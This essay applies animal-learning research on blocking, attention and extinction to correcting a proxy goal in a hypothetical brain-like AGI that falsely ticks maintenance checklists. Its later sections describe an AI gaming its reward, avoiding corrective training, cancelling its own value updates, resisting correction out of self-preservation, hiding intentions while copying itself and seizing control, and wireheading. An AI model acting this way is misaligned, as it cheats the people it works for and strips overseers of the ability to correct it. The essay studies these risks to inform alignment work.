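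If so, any surprise after the tone should restore learning. Pearce and Hall tested this by presenting the tone twice without a shock just before the stronger shocks began. The rats then learned about the stronger shock as quickly as the rats trained with the light, even though the two omissions might have been expected to teach them that the tone was harmless. In a further experiment, one unexpectedly strong shock at the end of training made the rats lose their fear faster once the shocks stopped. A surprise could therefore speed up either the gain or the loss of fear, depending on what came next.

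Nasser and colleagues think both kinds of attention exist. Studies tend to support Mackintosh's theory when many cues compete, and Pearce and Hall's when only one or a few are present. The two may also depend on different parts of the brain. In the basolateral amygdala, some neurons fire more whether a reward is larger or smaller than expected, as Pearce and Hall's formula requires. Switching this region off made rats worse at learning about changed rewards. Evidence for Mackintosh's kind of attention comes from the prelimbic cortex, at the front of the rat's brain.

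### Learning about a cue after it has been blocked

Jones and Haselgrove (2013), in *Blocking and Associability Change*, note that several theories, including these two, attribute blocking to restricted attention to the added cue. If that attention stays low, the animal should have trouble learning about the cue later, even in a new situation. If blocking results only from a lack of prediction error, the animal should learn about the cue as easily as one it has never seen.

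In an experiment that Nasser and colleagues describe, healthy rats were slow to learn that a previously blocked cue now predicted reward by itself. Rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex learned faster. The damage had not prevented blocking, so an animal can show blocking without afterwards ignoring the blocked cue.

Rodríguez, Alonso and Lombas (2006), in *Previous blocking trials impede learning about the added CS during compound conditioning*, similarly found that earlier blocking trials impeded rats' learning about the added cue. The rats first learned about a weak shock, and a stronger shock later followed both cues. Designers would face a situation close to this if they raised a system's reward only after an early proxy had been blocking the intended concept for some time.

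People show the effect too. Forty students learned to diagnose invented diseases from lists of symptoms. They first learned that one symptom meant a disease, then saw a second symptom added to it with the same diagnosis, which should block learning about the second. Next, the blocked symptom appeared in a new combination that meant a new disease, while unfamiliar symptoms appeared in a combination that meant another. The students learned both combinations equally well.

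The experimenters then showed the blocked symptom with one of the unfamiliar ones, so that the two suggested different diseases. The students chose the unfamiliar symptom's disease 58 percent of the time and the blocked symptom's disease 22.5 percent. In a second experiment, with 56 students, the comparison symptom had appeared as often as the blocked one but without a diagnosis. The result was almost the same, 55 percent to 24 percent, so familiarity alone could not explain the preference. Eye-tracking studies have since found that people look less at blocked cues than at comparable control cues.

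These tests always gave the students other symptoms to attend to. The experimenters assumed that a blocked symptom shown alone would get full attention, but they did not test this.

Not every animal learns to ignore a blocked cue. *SSCC TD*, a paper on a computer model of conditioning, describes a test by Allen, Padilla and Gluck on rabbits that learned to blink at a signal. After a tone had blocked learning about a light, the researchers trained the rabbits on the light alone and compared them with rabbits for which the light was new. The researchers concluded that learned inattention did not explain the blocking. How much less attention an animal pays to a blocked cue may therefore depend on the species and the type of learning.

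### Teaching a concept that the system has learned to ignore

These findings come from animals and people, and nobody has tested whether they apply to a brain-like AGI. Its programmers might give every concept a fixed learning rate, and then blocking would leave no lasting inattention. But if they copied the brain's attention mechanisms, the intended concept could be harder to teach after a long period of blocking than when it first formed.

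Suppose the learning rate for the ticked checklist stays at 0.2, while the rate for finished work has dropped from 0.2 to 0.05. The designers then double the reward from 1 to 2. Finished work gains only 0.2 in value, and the checklist gains the other 0.8. With equal rates, each would have gained 0.5. While the larger reward lasts, the system will do a repair only if the penalty for effort is below 0.2, rather than below 0.5.

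A separate reward signal would not necessarily avoid this problem. A new value function starts without the old predictions, but if the lower learning rate is attached to the concept, it carries over, and the checklist would again gain four times as much as finished work. Designers would have reason to correct a proxy early, before the system had spent thousands of jobs learning that finished work added nothing to its predictions of the reward.

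### What a surprise would teach the maintenance system

Under Pearce and Hall's theory, designers could restore the lost attention with a surprise. Suppose a ticked checklist has a value of 1, finished work has a value of 0, and both concepts are equally noticeable (S = 0.2). The system does a good repair, ticks the list, and receives no reward. Both learning rates are zero for this job, so neither value changes, but the difference of 1 between the predicted and actual reward raises both rates to 1 for the next job.

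The next job brings the usual reward of 1, and each concept gains 0.2 × 1 × 1 = 0.2. The checklist now has a value of 1.2 and finished work 0.2. After subtracting 0.1 for effort, honest work scores 1.3 and false ticking 1.2, so the system prefers to do the repair. But the two values now add up to a predicted reward of 1.4. If later jobs bring the total back to 1 by lowering both values equally, the checklist returns to 1 and finished work to 0. Surprise has restarted learning for both the proxy and the intended concept, and the difference between their values has not changed.

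Mackintosh's theory is more favourable here. Finished work predicted no reward and none came, so this time it was the better predictor and its learning rate rises. On the next job, finished work can gain far more value than the checklist, because each concept learns from its own error and the checklist's value is already close to 1. But the usual reward on that job would make the checklist the better predictor again and lower the learning rate for finished work. A series of surprises might still narrow the gap, but the theory gives only the direction of each change in learning rate, so nobody can calculate how many surprises it would take.

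Both calculations assume that the system is thinking only about the ticked checklist and the finished repair. After an unexpected refusal, it would more likely think about the refusal, and might wonder whether the overseer was in a bad mood, the form had gone missing, or one of the ticks was too faint to read. Since active thoughts get the credit, any of these could gain value when the next reward arrives. A system that rechecked its form before being rewarded might come to value neat ticks even more, while one that thought mainly about the overseer might come to value approval instead.

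The designers would therefore have to control what the system was thinking about, both when the surprise came and when the next reward followed. They could ask it to inspect the repair just before each of these moments and hide the checklist. But the system could still think about the checklist without seeing it, so they would also need a way to see which concepts were active.

They might have to supervise for a long time. Pearce and Hall suggest that an animal's attention to a cue probably depends on an average over many past trials, because a single uneventful trial does not make animals ignore a cue. If the maintenance system averaged over a hundred jobs, one complete surprise would raise the learning rates to only 0.01. Finished work would then gain about 0.002 on each of the next hundred jobs, and the system would need to have the repair in mind during all of them.

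Refusing to reward good work also has a drawback. To the extent that the system learns by the simple rule, each refusal lowers the value it assigns to finished work. An experiment that Nasser and colleagues describe suggests a way to avoid this. Rats learned that a light always came before a tone, and that food followed the pair half the time. For some rats, the experimenters then left out the tone on the trials without food. These rats later learned faster when a new outcome followed the light. The missing tone had increased their attention to the light, although the amount of food had stayed the same.

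The overseer could try something similar by sending a confirmation message after every repair inspection, then occasionally omitting the message while still pressing the button. This would surprise the system without punishing good work. But the extra attention would go to whatever the system was thinking about before the message failed to arrive, which could still be the checklist.

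## Correcting with cases where the proxy and the intended concept disagree

When every job includes both a ticked checklist and a finished repair, the system can't learn from a larger reward or a surprise which of the two earns the reward. Designers could separate them by including jobs where only one is present. The overseer would withhold the reward when the system ticked the list without doing the work, and would give it for finished work even if nobody had ticked the list. After an unrewarded false tick, the checklist no longer fully predicts reward, and a rewarded repair without a ticked list lets finished work gain value on its own.

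### How quickly value moves

Suppose a ticked checklist has a value of 1 and finished work has a value of 0, both with a learning rate of 0.2. The system ticks the list, skips the repair and gets no reward. Only the checklist concept is active, so its value falls to 0.8. Over the next jobs, the system does the work and ticks the list, so both concepts are active and the reward is 1. They share the error of 0.2 equally, so the checklist's value rises to 0.9 and the value of finished work rises to 0.1.

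Each later case takes away a fifth of the checklist's remaining value, and the honest jobs that follow restore half of the loss. The checklist therefore keeps 90 percent of its value each time, and seven cases reduce it to 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. Five honest jobs are enough to close more than 90 percent of the error. Adding more before the next disagreement case, even a thousand, would change almost nothing, so it would neither help the correction nor undo it.

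The order of the cases matters more. If the designers withheld the reward from one false tick after another, with no honest jobs in between, they would extinguish only the proxy. The concept of finished work is not active during extinction, so it gains nothing until rewarded work resumes, and the two concepts then share the error equally.

| False ticks without reward | Checklist / finished work, honest jobs between the cases | Checklist / finished work, honest jobs only afterwards |
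|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.90 / 0.10 |
| 7 | 0.48 / 0.52 | 0.60 / 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.12 / 0.88 | 0.51 / 0.49 |
| No limit | 0.00 / 1.00 | 0.50 / 0.50 |

A system that prefers cheating would tend to produce the last column on its own. After the first unrewarded false tick, cheating scores 0.8 and honest work scores 0.7, after subtracting 0.1 for effort. Both scores have fallen by the same amount, so the system still prefers to cheat. The designers would have to get it to do some jobs honestly, perhaps by assigning repairs so quick that a false tick saves no effort.

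Rewarding a repair at a site with no checklist avoids this difficulty because the system does not have to cheat. The value of finished work rises from 0 to 0.2. The next ordinary jobs then bring less reward than the system predicts, so both values fall by 0.1, again leaving the checklist at 0.9 and finished work at 0.1.

The figure of seven depends on the learning rates. If long blocking had lowered the learning rate for finished work to 0.05, the checklist would regain four fifths of each loss, and halving its value would take about seventeen cases. If learning from a missing reward were half as fast as usual, the designers would need about fourteen unrewarded false ticks, but still only seven rewarded repairs without a list.

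### Cues that precede both reward and no reward

During such a correction, the checklist would appear on both rewarded and unrewarded jobs, while finished work would appear only on rewarded ones. *Separate Training Influences Relative Validity* (Mehta, Dumont and colleagues, 2004) describes a similar arrangement that Allan Wagner and three colleagues studied in rats in 1968. On each trial, rats in both groups received a light together with either tone A or tone B. In one group, a shock always followed the light with tone A and never followed the light with tone B. In the other group, a shock followed each combination half the time.

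The light therefore came before a shock on 50 percent of its trials in both groups, but the rats responded to it less when tone A was the better predictor. Psychologists call this the relative-validity effect, because a cue's influence depends on how well it predicts the outcome compared with the other cues present. Later researchers found the effect in pigeons and in people's judgements.

The Rescorla-Wagner rule explains the effect only if the rats learned faster from a shock than from its absence, as the usual form of the rule assumes. If they learned equally fast from both, the light would end with a strength of 0.33 in both groups. If they learned twice as fast from a shock, the light would end at 0.44 in the group with unreliable tones and 0.33 in the other.

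Other experiments fit the rule less well. Mehta and colleagues report that Murphy, Baker and Fouquet (2001) trained rats on three pairs of cues that shared one cue. One pair signalled the outcome for some rats and two pairs did for others, but in both groups the outcome followed the shared cue half the time. The rule predicts that the shared cue will gain up to twice as much strength when two pairs signal the outcome, but the two groups responded to it about equally.

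In *The fate of redundant cues*, Jones and Pearce (2014) compared this kind of uninformative cue directly with a blocked one. Rats received sugar water after cue A alone and after A with X, which should block learning about X. They also received it after Y with B, but not after Y with C. They met X and Y equally often over 24 sessions. Under the simple rule, X should end with no strength if A is fully trained, and Y should end with about a third of the maximum.

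The rats instead went to the sugar-water well more often during X than during Y. The difference was clear in the first test and absent in the second, but it remained significant when Jones and Pearce averaged the two. This would be good news for the designers, because a blocked concept may have more value than the rule predicts, and a concept that occurs both with and without reward may have less.

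None of these experiments gave the uninformative cue a head start, however. Kamin's alternating trials with the noise did. They resemble the correction proposed here, yet his rats showed no sign of having learned about the light. The rule predicts that seven cases are enough at a chosen learning rate, but a real learner might need many more.

### When undone work takes the blame

A system that skips a repair probably knows it has done so. "The work is undone" could then be a separate active concept, like tone B in Wagner's experiment, and it would receive part of the negative update when the reward failed to arrive.

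With equal learning rates, this changes where the values settle. Honest jobs still bring a reward of 1, so the values of the checklist and finished work must add up to 1. False ticks bring no reward, so the values of the checklist and undone work must add up to 0. If the checklist starts at 1, the values settle at 0.67 for the checklist, 0.33 for finished work and −0.67 for undone work. More training of the same kind would not change them. Psychologists call this process protection from extinction. A cue that signals no reward accounts for the missing reward, so the cue beside it keeps its strength.

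The system would now look honest whenever it had the state of the repair in mind. Ticking off a job it knew was undone would score 0. But ticking it off without checking whether the repair held would score 0.67, because neither finished nor undone work would be active. So if the system did not want to fix a fault, it would score higher by not checking for one.

Rewarding some repairs done without a checklist closes this gap. Those repairs set the value of finished work at 1. The checklist's value then has to fall to 0 for the prediction on ordinary jobs to be right, and the value of undone work has to return to 0 too. Using both kinds of disagreement case is therefore safer than only punishing false ticks.

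The experiment by Mehta and colleagues gives this some support. They used a relative-validity design with food, and also trained one of the two informative cues separately. As the rule predicts, rats responded less to the common cue if the separately trained cue had signalled food than if it had signalled no food. But two other theories fitted the full pattern of results better, and the comparison included no group for which the separately trained cue was neutral.

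### Blocked cues that recover

In *Recovery from blocking achieved by extinguishing the blocking CS*, Blaisdell, Gunther and Miller (1999) found that rats recovered responding to a blocked cue after the original cue was presented repeatedly without the outcome, although they had received no further training with the blocked cue. Responding was measured by how far a cue stopped the rats from licking. This result conflicts with the simple rule, under which extinguishing the proxy alone would teach a system nothing about the intended concept.

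Recovery from blocking took many extinction presentations. When the rats had originally learned about the single cue and the pair in the same phase of training, two hundred presentations were enough to weaken blocking. When they had learned about the single cue first, as in Kamin's experiments and the maintenance system, two hundred did not weaken it, and recovery appeared after eight hundred. Extinguishing one cue restored responding only to the blocked cue that had accompanied it.

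The comparator hypothesis, the retrieval account of blocking, would explain the recovery. According to *Selectivity in associative learning*, the blocked cue brings the original one to mind, and the animal compares how strongly each predicts the outcome. In one version, the animal subtracts some proportion of the original cue's strength from the blocked cue's. If both have a strength of 1 and the proportion is 0.8, the response to the blocked cue is 0.2, and it rises to 1 once the original cue is extinguished. If a brain-like AGI worked this way, withholding reward from false ticks would be enough to bring out a hidden value it already placed on finished work.

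In relative-validity experiments that Mehta and colleagues cite, extinguishing the better predictor also strengthened responding to the common cue. *Cue competition as a retrieval deficit* (Denniston, Savastano and colleagues, 2003) reports a similar recovery after overshadowing. In its experiments, an overshadowed cue could pass value to another cue paired with it only if the experimenters had first extinguished the stronger cue. This matters because a value function has to pass value back from later events to earlier ones, and a hidden value that could not do this would be of little use in training.

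But Kamin found no such recovery, and in 1996 Williams argued that cue competition is a failure to learn. Jones and Pearce tested the comparator account in another way. Their rats responded more to cue B than to cue X, though sugar water had always followed both. On that account, this was because X had been paired with A, an excellent predictor, and B with Y, a mediocre one. Jones and Pearce then stopped rewarding A and began rewarding Y, which should have removed the difference, but the rats still responded more to B.

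In *When more is less*, Pineño, Urushihara and Miller found that extra training with the original cue, after the training with both cues, weakened blocking. A simple comparison predicts the opposite, because a stronger partner should suppress the blocked cue more, while the Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts no change in a cue that is absent. Blaisdell and colleagues also considered that animals might revise what they have learned about an absent cue as its partner loses strength. Extinguishing the partner would then create the blocked cue's missing value, whereas under the comparator hypothesis the value was already learned and extinction only lets it affect behavior.

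Designers could not count on an AGI having either process unless they had built it in. Comparison would also have a drawback, because it could hide a proxy as easily as an intended concept. For example, if good repairs later went unrewarded for a long time, the concept of finished work would lose strength and the checklist might regain its influence.

### Responses that come back

Extinction is often temporary. Mark Bouton, a psychologist at the University of Vermont, has gathered evidence that extinguished responses can return with time (spontaneous recovery), after a change of place (renewal), or after a new encounter with the outcome (reinstatement). On Bouton's account, the animal keeps much of the original learning and adds new learning that depends on the circumstances of extinction.

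An extinguished response may return under some conditions but not others. Thanellou and Green, in *Spontaneous recovery but not reinstatement of the extinguished conditioned eyeblink response*, found that rats' extinguished blink response came back with time but not after the rats were exposed to the outcome again. Weidemann and Kehoe, in *Stimulus specificity of concurrent recovery in the rabbit nictitating membrane response*, extinguished rabbits' eyelid responses to one cue, such as a tone, and then paired a different cue, such as a light, with the outcome. The response to the first cue recovered strongly, even though the new training didn't include that cue. By analogy, teaching the maintenance system a new sign of success might revive its interest in ticked checklists.

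Under the simple rule, if the checklist's value had reached 0, there would be no value left to recover. But false ticking can score 0 while the checklist still has value. Suppose the designers carry out the correction in special sessions that the system can recognise, so the feature "this is a correction session" is active throughout them. With equal learning rates, the checklist ends with a value of 0.5, finished work with 1 and the session feature with −0.5. False ticking then scores 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 in the sessions, so the proxy seems to have gone.

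Back on ordinary jobs, the session concept is no longer active and false ticking scores 0.5. Honest work now has a predicted reward of 1.5, so the first ordinary rewards lower both values, which settle at 0.25 for the checklist and 0.75 for finished work. The correction has moved most of the value, but a test during the sessions would have missed the 0.25 that remained on the checklist. This is a simple version of renewal, and it gives the designers a reason to scatter unmarked disagreement cases among ordinary jobs, at many sites and over a long period.

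Animal research also suggests that extinction lasts longer when the outcome still occurs, but separately from the cue. In an experiment from *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, animals had learned that a sound preceded alcohol. One group then heard the sound without alcohol. A second group did too, but also received alcohol at unpredictable times between the sounds. When the sound preceded alcohol again, the first group quickly resumed licking in anticipation, while the second took much longer. Mickley, DiSorbo and colleagues (2009), in *Explicit disassociation of a conditioned stimulus and unconditioned stimulus during extinction training*, likewise found that presenting a taste and its unpleasant outcome separately sped up extinction of the aversion and reduced its return.

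Both findings support giving rewards when the checklist is absent, as well as withholding them when it is present. Random rewards would be risky for the maintenance system, because whatever it happened to be thinking about would gain value. Rewarding repairs at sites without a checklist would separate the checklist from reward while crediting the right concept.

Mixing rewarded and unrewarded jobs may make a proxy harder to extinguish. *Inhibitory Stimulus–Response Associations Influence the Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect* (Seitz, Stolyarova and Blaisdell, 2024) discusses the well-documented finding that animals take longer to stop responding to a cue that has only sometimes brought reward than to one that always has. An overseer who had occasionally caught false ticks for months might therefore find the checklist harder to extinguish than one who had never caught any. The simple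 rule does not predict this, since under that rule a cue that sometimes goes unrewarded should be weaker to begin with.

### Who has to notice the disagreement

These calculations all assume that the overseer can tell a finished repair from a false tick, and that the reward reflects the difference. If the overseer mistakenly rewards 30 percent of false ticks, the checklist's value settles near 0.3 and that of finished work near 0.7, however many cases the system meets. The system would then cheat on any repair that required more than 0.7 in effort, or learn which false ticks the overseer would reward.

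The designers also have to know which proxy they are correcting. Cases in which a repair was ticked off but not done distinguish the checklist from the repair, but not a lasting repair from one that holds only until the inspection. A system that valued passing inspections would receive every reward the designers meant for finished work. To correct it, they would need cases in which a repair passed inspection and later failed, and they would have to take the later failure into account when assigning the reward.

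Finally, the disagreement has to be present in the system's thoughts. Suppose the system believes it has fixed a boiler and ticks the list, but gets no reward because the overseer finds a leak. The concept "the work is done" is active along with the checklist, although it is false. Both concepts lose 0.2 and the next good jobs restore 0.2 to each, so the correction achieves nothing. The overseer would have to show the system the leak first, so that it no longer thought the work was done when the overseer withheld the reward.

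## Why the corrective experience may never reach the value function

Blocking seems to end on its own, because it lasts only while the proxy predicts reward correctly. As soon as a checklist is ticked but the repair is unfinished, or the reverse, the prediction is wrong, and the error restarts learning. Designers who kept training the system throughout its working life might then need no special plan for correcting it.

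*Low stakes alignment*, by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, explains when this kind of reasoning works. If no single decision matters much, developers can train a system on the decisions that arise, without having to anticipate the tricky ones. When the system misbehaves, they collect more data and keep training, and its behaviour changes before anything irreversible happens. They then only have to make sure that the reward signal matches what they want, as it does when a careful overseer gives the rewards.

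This is convincing for much of what the maintenance system does. If it marks a dripping tap as fixed when it isn't, somebody complains, the overseer withholds the reward, and the checklist loses value. The designers would also have to reward some honest repairs, but the only harm done while the system learned would be a few dripping taps.

However, the argument assumes that the harm is reversible and that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people.

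### When the error comes too late

Suppose the system falsely ticks off a boiler's safety valve on its checklist and the boiler explodes. The overseer withholds the reward and the checklist loses value, as it would after a false tick for the tap. The learning rule has worked, but too late to prevent the explosion.

Byrnes expects this problem on a much larger scale. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The technical alignment problem*, he describes how developers today train an agent, watch what it does, and if necessary turn it off, change something and try again. For example, when a boat in a racing game collected points by spinning in circles, developers could add waypoints to the reward.

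This stops working once an agent can plan around it. A sufficiently capable AGI would treat a shutdown as one more obstacle, and it might hide its intentions while it gathered resources and copied itself elsewhere. Byrnes thinks people could lose control all at once, because an AGI would tend to wait, as coup plotters do, until it was fairly confident of success.

Designers can't fully test for this in advance. *[Advanced Intro to AI Alignment] 2. What Values May an AI Learn?* calls the shift from situations where an AI could not take over the world to situations where it could a "distributional leap". If the proxy and the intended concept first diverge after that shift, the prediction error is of no use, because a failed test at that point might leave nobody able to make a correction.

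### Four reasons why a value persists

Even where mistakes are reversible, the system may never encounter the error or may not learn from it. Blocking is only one of four reasons a proxy could keep its value, and they call for different remedies. To tell them apart, designers could present the intended concept without the proxy. They would offer the system a repair at a site with no checklist, add a small incentive to take the job, and reward the finished work. They would also need to read the value function's scores, which would be easier if the system had separate value functions.

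| Why the proxy keeps its value | Does the system take the job? | Does a prediction error appear? | Does finished work gain value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deliberate avoidance | No | Only if someone makes it do the job | Only if someone makes it do the job |
| Stopped learning | Yes | Yes | No |
| Self-confirming prediction | Yes | Only if the reward overrides the prediction | Only if the reward overrides the prediction |

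With blocking, the learning process is intact but lacks the right experience. Designers can identify blocking if the score for a repair without a checklist rises once the reward arrives. A low score alone is not enough, because any of the four causes could produce it. The rise may be slow if the system has learned to ignore the concept, so designers should not conclude much from one or two jobs.

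An AGI may never have the corrective experience because it avoids situations that it foresees would change its desires. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration". He has never smoked, for example, because he doesn't want to become addicted. Programmers would welcome this avoidance in an AGI whose desires they liked, but not in one whose desires they were trying to correct.

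A maintenance system that understood its training could find excuses to decline sites without checklists. It could also do every supervised job honestly, so that the checklist always matched the work done. No prediction error would then arise, and the system would still want ticked checklists despite its perfect record.

A system may also skip repairs that lack checklists because it doesn't value them. To distinguish this from deliberate avoidance, designers could switch off learning for a day and tell the system so, though the test works only if the system believes them. A system that was protecting its values might then accept the inducement it had refused before, while one that merely found the job unattractive would respond to the inducement the same way whether or not learning was on.

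*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026) found that language models engineered to avoid high-reward actions could resist reinforcement learning. These models are not brain-like AGIs, and the result doesn't show how often such avoidance would arise on its own.

In the third case, the error arrives but the values don't change. Designers might have set the learning rate to zero, or the system might have hacked into itself and done so. Byrnes also imagines an AGI that builds a successor with different rules for updating its desires, or that inspects each update before it takes effect and cancels the ones it dislikes.

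A system might avoid correction without hacking anything. Credit goes to the thoughts that are active when the reward arrives, so the system could think hard about something else at that moment. To check whether learning had stopped altogether, designers could reward something new and unrelated, such as watering a plant. If watering plants gained value but finished work did not, designers would know that the problem affected only some concepts.

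The fourth cause is a prediction that produces its own confirmation. Byrnes thinks this happens with many gut reactions, because the steering part can pass on a learned prediction unchanged. If the idea of a spider causes strong arousal, that arousal also serves as the signal that the reaction was correct. The brain has no signal that garden spiders are harmless, so thousands of encounters may leave the fear unchanged. The writer Scott Alexander calls an expectation that resists evidence in this way a "trapped prior".

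The trap can be partial. Suppose the training signal is a mixture, with weight w on the system's own prediction V and weight 1 − w on the outside evidence r. The prediction error is then:

wV + (1 − w)r − V = (1 − w)(r − V)

If w is 0.9, the error is a tenth of its normal size. With a learning rate of 0.2, it would take about 34 unrewarded false ticks to halve the checklist's value, compared with about three normally. If w is 1, no number of false ticks would halve it.

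The maintenance system's reward code gives a reward of 0 whenever nobody presses the button, which keeps the system's predictions from confirming themselves. If the programmers instead treated an absent overseer as missing evidence and let the system's own prediction stand, that prediction would confirm itself after every unobserved false tick. The overseer could test for this by attending a job and clearly withholding the reward after a false tick. If the checklist's value fell only when the overseer was there, the prediction had been confirming itself. If the value didn't fall even then, learning had probably stopped.

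### Why a capable system would protect a proxy

Blocking may preserve a proxy early on because nothing contradicts it. By the time an experience that would contradict it is available, the system may understand its training well enough to avoid that experience. Blocking could therefore matter even if it were easy to reverse, as long as it lasted until the system could avoid correction.

Byrnes describes a "terrifying handoff" between two reasons for thinking an AGI is safe. Early in training, the AGI is too incompetent to interfere with changes to its values. Later it can interfere, so by then it must understand and endorse the process that changes its values. An undetected proxy could make that handoff fail.

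A system that plans for the future has a reason to interfere with its own correction, because it judges every plan by its present values, including plans that would change those values. Suppose the maintenance system wants to tick as many checklists as possible over the coming year. It expects to tick 1,000 if the designers leave it alone, but only 600 if they correct it, because real repairs take time. It judges both outcomes by its present value function, so it favours avoiding the correction, even though the corrected system would be happy with 600.

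Byrnes compares this to a man leading a years-long nuclear disarmament project. Someone offers him a drug that would leave him blissfully at peace with the world as it is. He refuses because he wants the project to succeed. His refusal is an example of instrumental convergence, in which agents with very different goals adopt the same intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and keeping their goals unchanged.

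Understanding the designers' intention doesn't remove the conflict. Byrnes quotes a thought experiment by Alexander in which aliens announce that they created humans and meant them to eat their own children, then ask people to line up for the missing gene. Even with proof of this, people would understand the intention and still reject it.

A reader commenting on Byrnes's *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* adds that crude values can be especially hard to give up. Someone who values the moon might mistake a paper circle on the ceiling for it. The circle is easy to protect, but valuing the real moon would mean trying to protect a distant rock, so the change would look worse by the person's present standards. A row of ticks is likewise easier to secure than a lasting repair.

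Byrnes considers an AGI's resistance to changes in its values "a very strong default" but not inevitable. The argument applies mainly to desires about the distant future. A system that cared only about the checklist in front of it would have little reason to protect its future values, although Byrnes thinks an AGI needs desires about the future to be effective. An AGI could also have other desires that led it to accept or even seek changes to its values.

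People fear brainwashing, but they often welcome the ways their desires have changed over the decades and think of themselves as older and wiser. Byrnes acknowledges that they may be rationalising changes they couldn't prevent, but he still takes their attitude as evidence that smart, ambitious and self-aware agents don't always resist change. An AGI that does want to stop an update might also be unable to.

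Designers would ideally give the system a desire to remain correctable, which researchers call corrigibility. But if the system had to learn this desire from rewards, a proxy such as "the overseer sees me cooperating" could block that learning too.

Developers can't rely on the system to dislike its own proxy. Byrnes thinks an AGI that wants something will probably come to want to keep wanting it, because having the desire makes the outcome more likely. People sometimes wish they had different desires, but he thinks this almost always involves pride or shame about how others see them. A machine without similar social feelings might rarely object to its own desires.

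### The danger of continuing to learn

Designers can't solve the problem just by ensuring that learning never stops. Byrnes describes the training of desires as "sculpting". Too little sculpting can leave an AGI with a poor early proxy, but too much can fit its desires so closely to the reward code that it exploits the code's errors. For example, if human feedback is part of the reward, the AGI might force people to give good ratings by kidnapping their families.

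In the maintenance system, the concept "the button is pressed" predicts reward perfectly by construction. If the system valued finished work first, this early value could block the button press from gaining value, but only until the overseer started making mistakes. Jobs that separate the checklist from the work would not help then, because the button press matches the reward in all of them. After enough mistakes, the system might value the button press itself and look for ways to force a press.

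Perfect training would also be unsafe. A value function that correctly predicted the reward from every plan would give a very high score to wireheading, in which the system hacks into its reward code and sets the signal as high as it can. If it did not predict this reward, it would by definition be misaligned with the reward signal. Byrnes instead judges an update by whether it brings the system's values closer to what the designers intended, so an update that makes wireheading more attractive is bad even if it improves prediction.

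Byrnes thinks people learn from some experiences but not others. He imagines an all-powerful being that offers him secret bargains at the expense of aliens he will never meet. On the first day, a speck of dust in one alien's eye would prevent 100,000 people from contracting HIV, and he accepts. The offers get worse until the tenth day, when his spouse would get a small bubble tea at the expense of a planet of billions of aliens, and he refuses. By contrast, an AGI rewarded only for its visible behaviour could learn from small undetected violations to commit larger ones.

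Part of his explanation is that human compassion depends on a learned detector of other people. The detector learns only while people are physically present, but it also responds to the thought of absent people. Getting away with harming absent people therefore doesn't teach the detector to ignore them, and the thought of the aliens' suffering still feels bad.

Designers could train the value function only on jobs that the overseer had inspected thoroughly. Unnoticed false ticks on the checklist would then not strengthen the proxy. But the proxy would still survive if the checklist matched the work on every inspected job.

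### Stopping updates or editing values

The simplest way to limit updates is to turn off value learning after a fixed time. Byrnes thinks this is too crude. In ordinary machine learning, stopping early helps when a system learns the real pattern first and the noise later. An AGI may instead learn an unwanted concept first, and blocking could keep that concept dominant until learning stopped.

Editing the value function directly would avoid this dependence on the order of learning, because an edit needs no prediction error and so an earlier proxy can't block it. Under Byrnes's plan, designers would find a concept such as "human flourishing" in the AGI's world-model and make it a very strong desire. They would then turn off value learning, or limit it so that this desire could never fade and no other could become comparably strong.

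If learning continued without such limits, the result would depend on the exact edit. Suppose a ticked checklist has a value of 1 and finished work has a value of 0. The table shows what these values would become if each of three different edits were followed by ordinary jobs with a reward of 1, assuming equal learning rates.

| Edit | Checklist / finished work just after the edit | Checklist / finished work after further jobs |
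|---|---|---|
| Add value to finished work | 1 / 1 | 0.5 / 0.5 |
| Move value from the checklist to finished work | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| Remove value from the checklist and make finished work very strong | 0 / 10 | −4.5 / 5.5 |

The second edit lasts because the values still add up to the actual reward. This leaves no prediction error, so finished work now blocks the checklist from gaining value. The third edit creates a large negative error, which eventually makes the system averse to checklists.

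The designers must also find the right concept. Byrnes raises the possibility that neurons active while someone in a video says "human flourishing" represent the words rather than flourishing itself. In the maintenance system, designers looking for the concept "the work is done" might instead edit "the overseer says the work is done" and so install a new proxy.

*We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* describes Byrnes's proposal as one of two plans that are more specific and practical than most. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), Byrnes still includes changing an AGI's desires directly as one of his two general ideas for alignment, but he is more pessimistic about the plan than when he proposed it in 2023.

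### When the valued concept changes

Byrnes considers dependence on training history the lesser danger of limiting updates. His main objection is that concepts change as a system learns. An AGI that wants to do what its human supervisor wants might at first think of the supervisor as having one consistent set of goals. If it later learns that people's goals conflict and vary with the situation, it is no longer clear what the original desire refers to.

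Such a change could come after years of good behaviour. Byrnes imagines an AGI that has been scrupulously helpful for seven years, then reads a philosophy book and becomes convinced that everything is conscious. When it applies its old values to this new view of the world, it may stop valuing human lives above rocks.

An AGI might also abandon a confused concept and form new ones with no value attached. The maintenance system could replace "the work is done" with "the fault is gone" and "the building will stay safe". If value learning were off, the new concepts would stay at zero value and the system would be indifferent to them. If it were on, the next reward would be unexpected and the new concepts could gain value. But if the old concept remained active alongside them, it could block them from gaining that value.

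People may underestimate this problem because terms such as "human flourishing" partly mean "good". People judge whether an unfamiliar situation counts as flourishing by repeatedly consulting their own social instincts. An AGI without similar instincts might settle on an almost random preference, or dislike every option and do nothing.

A commenter on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* doubts that the difference is so great, arguing that models such as Claude Opus already reason in detail about somewhat unfamiliar cases and that much of human morality comes from culture. Byrnes's post answers a similar objection by saying that such cases are not truly new to a language model, because its training text contains many science fiction stories and people's reactions to them.

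Researchers also disagree about how bad the results would be. Some expect human extinction, while others expect a gradual decline or a good future that falls short of what was possible. Byrnes leans towards the more drastic outcomes, but admits he has no crisp argument for this view.
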